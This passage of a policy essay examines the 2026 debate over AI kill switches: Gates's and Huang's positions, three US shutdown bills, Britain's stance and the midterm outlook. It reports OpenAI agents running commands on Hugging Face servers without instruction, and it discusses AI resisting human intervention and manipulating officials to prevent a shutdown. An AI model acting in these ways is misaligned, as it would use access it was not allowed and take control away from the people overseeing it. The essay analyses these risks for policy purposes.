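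Huang has more money at stake than any of the earlier speakers, since nearly every data centre that a slowdown would delay is a customer of Nvidia or a potential one. The proposals for chips that stop working without regular authorisation would also depend on chip designers, above all Nvidia. If governments wanted a worldwide off switch, they would therefore need Huang's cooperation, although he sees no danger that would require one.

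### Gates and the computers that AI doesn't yet grab

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was also dismissive of the off switch that month, but he was very worried about AI. On 26 August he had published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, proposing new taxes and bans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that he thought dealing with the risks urgently should be "the world's top priority".

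A month later Kristen Welker interviewed Gates for NBC's *Meet the Press*. Before the broadcast, Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, reported that Gates thought AI could kill on that scale and quoted him as saying "There's never been a weapon as powerful." In the interview, aired on 27 September, he called the kill switch "kind of a weird thing" and said "It's not enough to have a kill switch", according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). He was more immediately concerned about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

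His most contentious remark to Welker was that "we're not yet at the point" where AI systems "autonomously grab computers" and nobody can shut them down. He also said that the discussion of kill switches "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". Giella reports that he wanted policymakers to require monitoring instead.

Gates's "not yet" limits his claim to the present, as Schmidt's "currently" did in 2016. But Schmidt was dismissing a warning about the future, while Gates was arguing about which precaution to take first. Quoted alone, the sentence about grabbing computers would make Gates look like Trump's ally, even though he had just compared AI to the worst weapons in history.

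One of the two parts of Gates's claim was already out of date. That summer, OpenAI's agents had run commands on Hugging Face's servers although nobody had told them to, which is close to autonomously grabbing computers. The other part was still true, because OpenAI could shut down the models behind the agents. Gates's claim is true if both things have to happen together, but it is closer to being false than it sounds.

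It is uncertain how long Gates's claim will stay true. If Amodei's forecast was right, a swarm able to take over the internet might exist between March and September 2027. Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law, and companies would then need time to comply. So even someone who agrees with Gates about the present has a reason to discuss kill switches now.

The jibe about nontechnical people is unfair to at least some of those involved. Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman behind one of the kill-switch bills, has a degree in computer science from Stanford. OpenAI's engineers also took the idea seriously enough to make automatic shutdown procedures a goal.

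Gates has a stronger case when he says that a switch is not enough. Suppose someone uses an AI model to work out how to make a dangerous virus. By the time anyone turns off the model, that person already has the instructions. The AI has done what its user asked, without resisting shutdown. A system that detects and refuses such requests could prevent the harm, but turning off the model afterwards could only prevent further misuse. Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, reports that Gates considers this kind of misuse the more immediate danger.

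But Gates's remedy, like the kill switch, fails for copies of a model that the developer can't reach. A terrorist running an open-weight model can leave out the monitor.

The two measures also depend on each other. As OpenAI's alert in June showed, a monitor is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds, and turning the system off is one obvious way to do that.

Gates disagreed with Trump about who should impose the safeguards. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates, formerly an AI optimist, thinks neither a kill switch nor self-regulation would be enough. Osmonbekov published the article on 30 September, the day after Trump asked the companies to regulate themselves.

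### Bills that would require a switch

While Trump was saying that people would always have something to stop the machines, members of both parties in Congress were trying to guarantee it by law. Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worked on the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down. It would also let the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence step in if a system was causing harm.

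Lieu explained the bill by saying that powerful AI can escape control, act very dangerously and "even resist human intervention". He concluded that somebody had to build the switch and decide who may use it, whereas Nye and Obama had cited the switch as a reason not to worry about such systems.

His bill supports two of the five assumptions. A developer that must maintain a shutdown system is more likely to know where its copies are running. OpenAI needed nine days to find that out. And if the company doesn't want to lose the revenue, an official with no revenue at stake can order the shutdown.

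The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June are a poor substitute for such a law, because a company that could identify its foreign customers could have obeyed the same letter and left the models running for Americans. In an emergency the government would want an order that clearly requires a shutdown, and Lieu said his bill would give it "the clear authority and process" to issue one.

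Much would depend on whether each of the three officials could order a shutdown alone. That would lead to more false alarms, as with the guards of a boxed AI. But if all three had to agree, anyone who wanted to prevent a shutdown would need to persuade only one of them. Both a company's lobbyists and a manipulative AI could try that.

The bill does less to help people notice danger in time, because officials step in when a system is already causing harm. That is soon enough for slow or limited harm, but too late for the fast, irreversible harm that worried Wiener.

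John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for people to shut down an AI system in an emergency. The bill covered the physical ability to stop a system, which companies with models in their own data centres mostly have already. The Senate blocked it in September, the same month Trump called the danger a hoax.

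A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses the problem of finding AI agents. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for tracking them, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and granting or revoking their access. Gottheimer said that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could see them or verify who had built them.

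He was exaggerating, since many companies do keep track of their own agents. But Hugging Face did not know in July whose agents had broken in, and a reliable way to identify them could have saved days. Revoking access is also less disruptive than a full shutdown. It could have kept OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers while customers went on using the company's models. However, NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and an agent that has stolen somebody's password will look like a legitimate user.

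| Bill | What it would do | Assumptions it supports | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Developers maintain a way to suspend or shut down powerful systems; three senior officials can step in | People can reach every copy; they are willing to bear the cost | Copies outside the developer's control; harm that is quick and irreversible |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Developers install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency | People can still act | Who decides, and whether they will want to |
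| Stop Rogue AI Act (Lawler and Gottheimer) | NIST develops standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents | People notice in time; they can reach every copy | Developers and criminals who ignore the standards |

None of the three can do much to ensure that everyone acts together, as assumed, because American law doesn't bind a developer in China. Requiring a company to have a switch also doesn't guarantee that the system can't reach it or that the operators will use it.

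### A switch in Washington

Britain had the same debate but less power to act. Andy Burnham's new government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale reported. The objection in the headline of Hale's article was that superintelligent systems would "steamroll" the country anyway. The people who run the leading AI companies live in the United States, as Turner remarked to Trump. A British switch could stop data centres in Britain, but most of the models British people use belong to companies elsewhere, and other countries' systems would keep running.

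This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker argument against having one. Britain could still require its hospitals, banks and power companies to be able to disconnect AI agents from their systems and work without them. That would limit what a dangerous model in Texas could do in Leeds, though it wouldn't stop the model itself. It would also make a shutdown less disruptive if the Americans ever ordered one.

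Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June because of a letter from an American government department, and its British customers lost access along with everyone else. The models could therefore be switched off in Britain, but the British government had no say in when. A country in that position gains more from an agreement with Washington about when to switch models off than from having its own off switch.

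### After the midterms

The bills' prospects changed in November, when the Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that 81% of voters in the group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. He urged the new Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act and another bill on reporting AI incidents. An advocacy group's own poll is weak evidence of what voters want, and someone can support "AI safety" without having an opinion about shutdown systems.

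Technical failures had also disrupted email, air travel and banking that month, affecting Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country. Clayton holds one of the three offices that could order a shutdown under Lieu and Moran's bill. If officials had suspected a rogue AI, he would have had to decide whether to shut it down before his staff knew what had gone wrong. Shutting down the wrong system could have caused another outage.

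By 19 November, Congress had made little progress towards enacting any of these requirements. A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a kill-switch law would need either many Republican votes or the signature of Trump, who has said that people will always have something to stop the machines.
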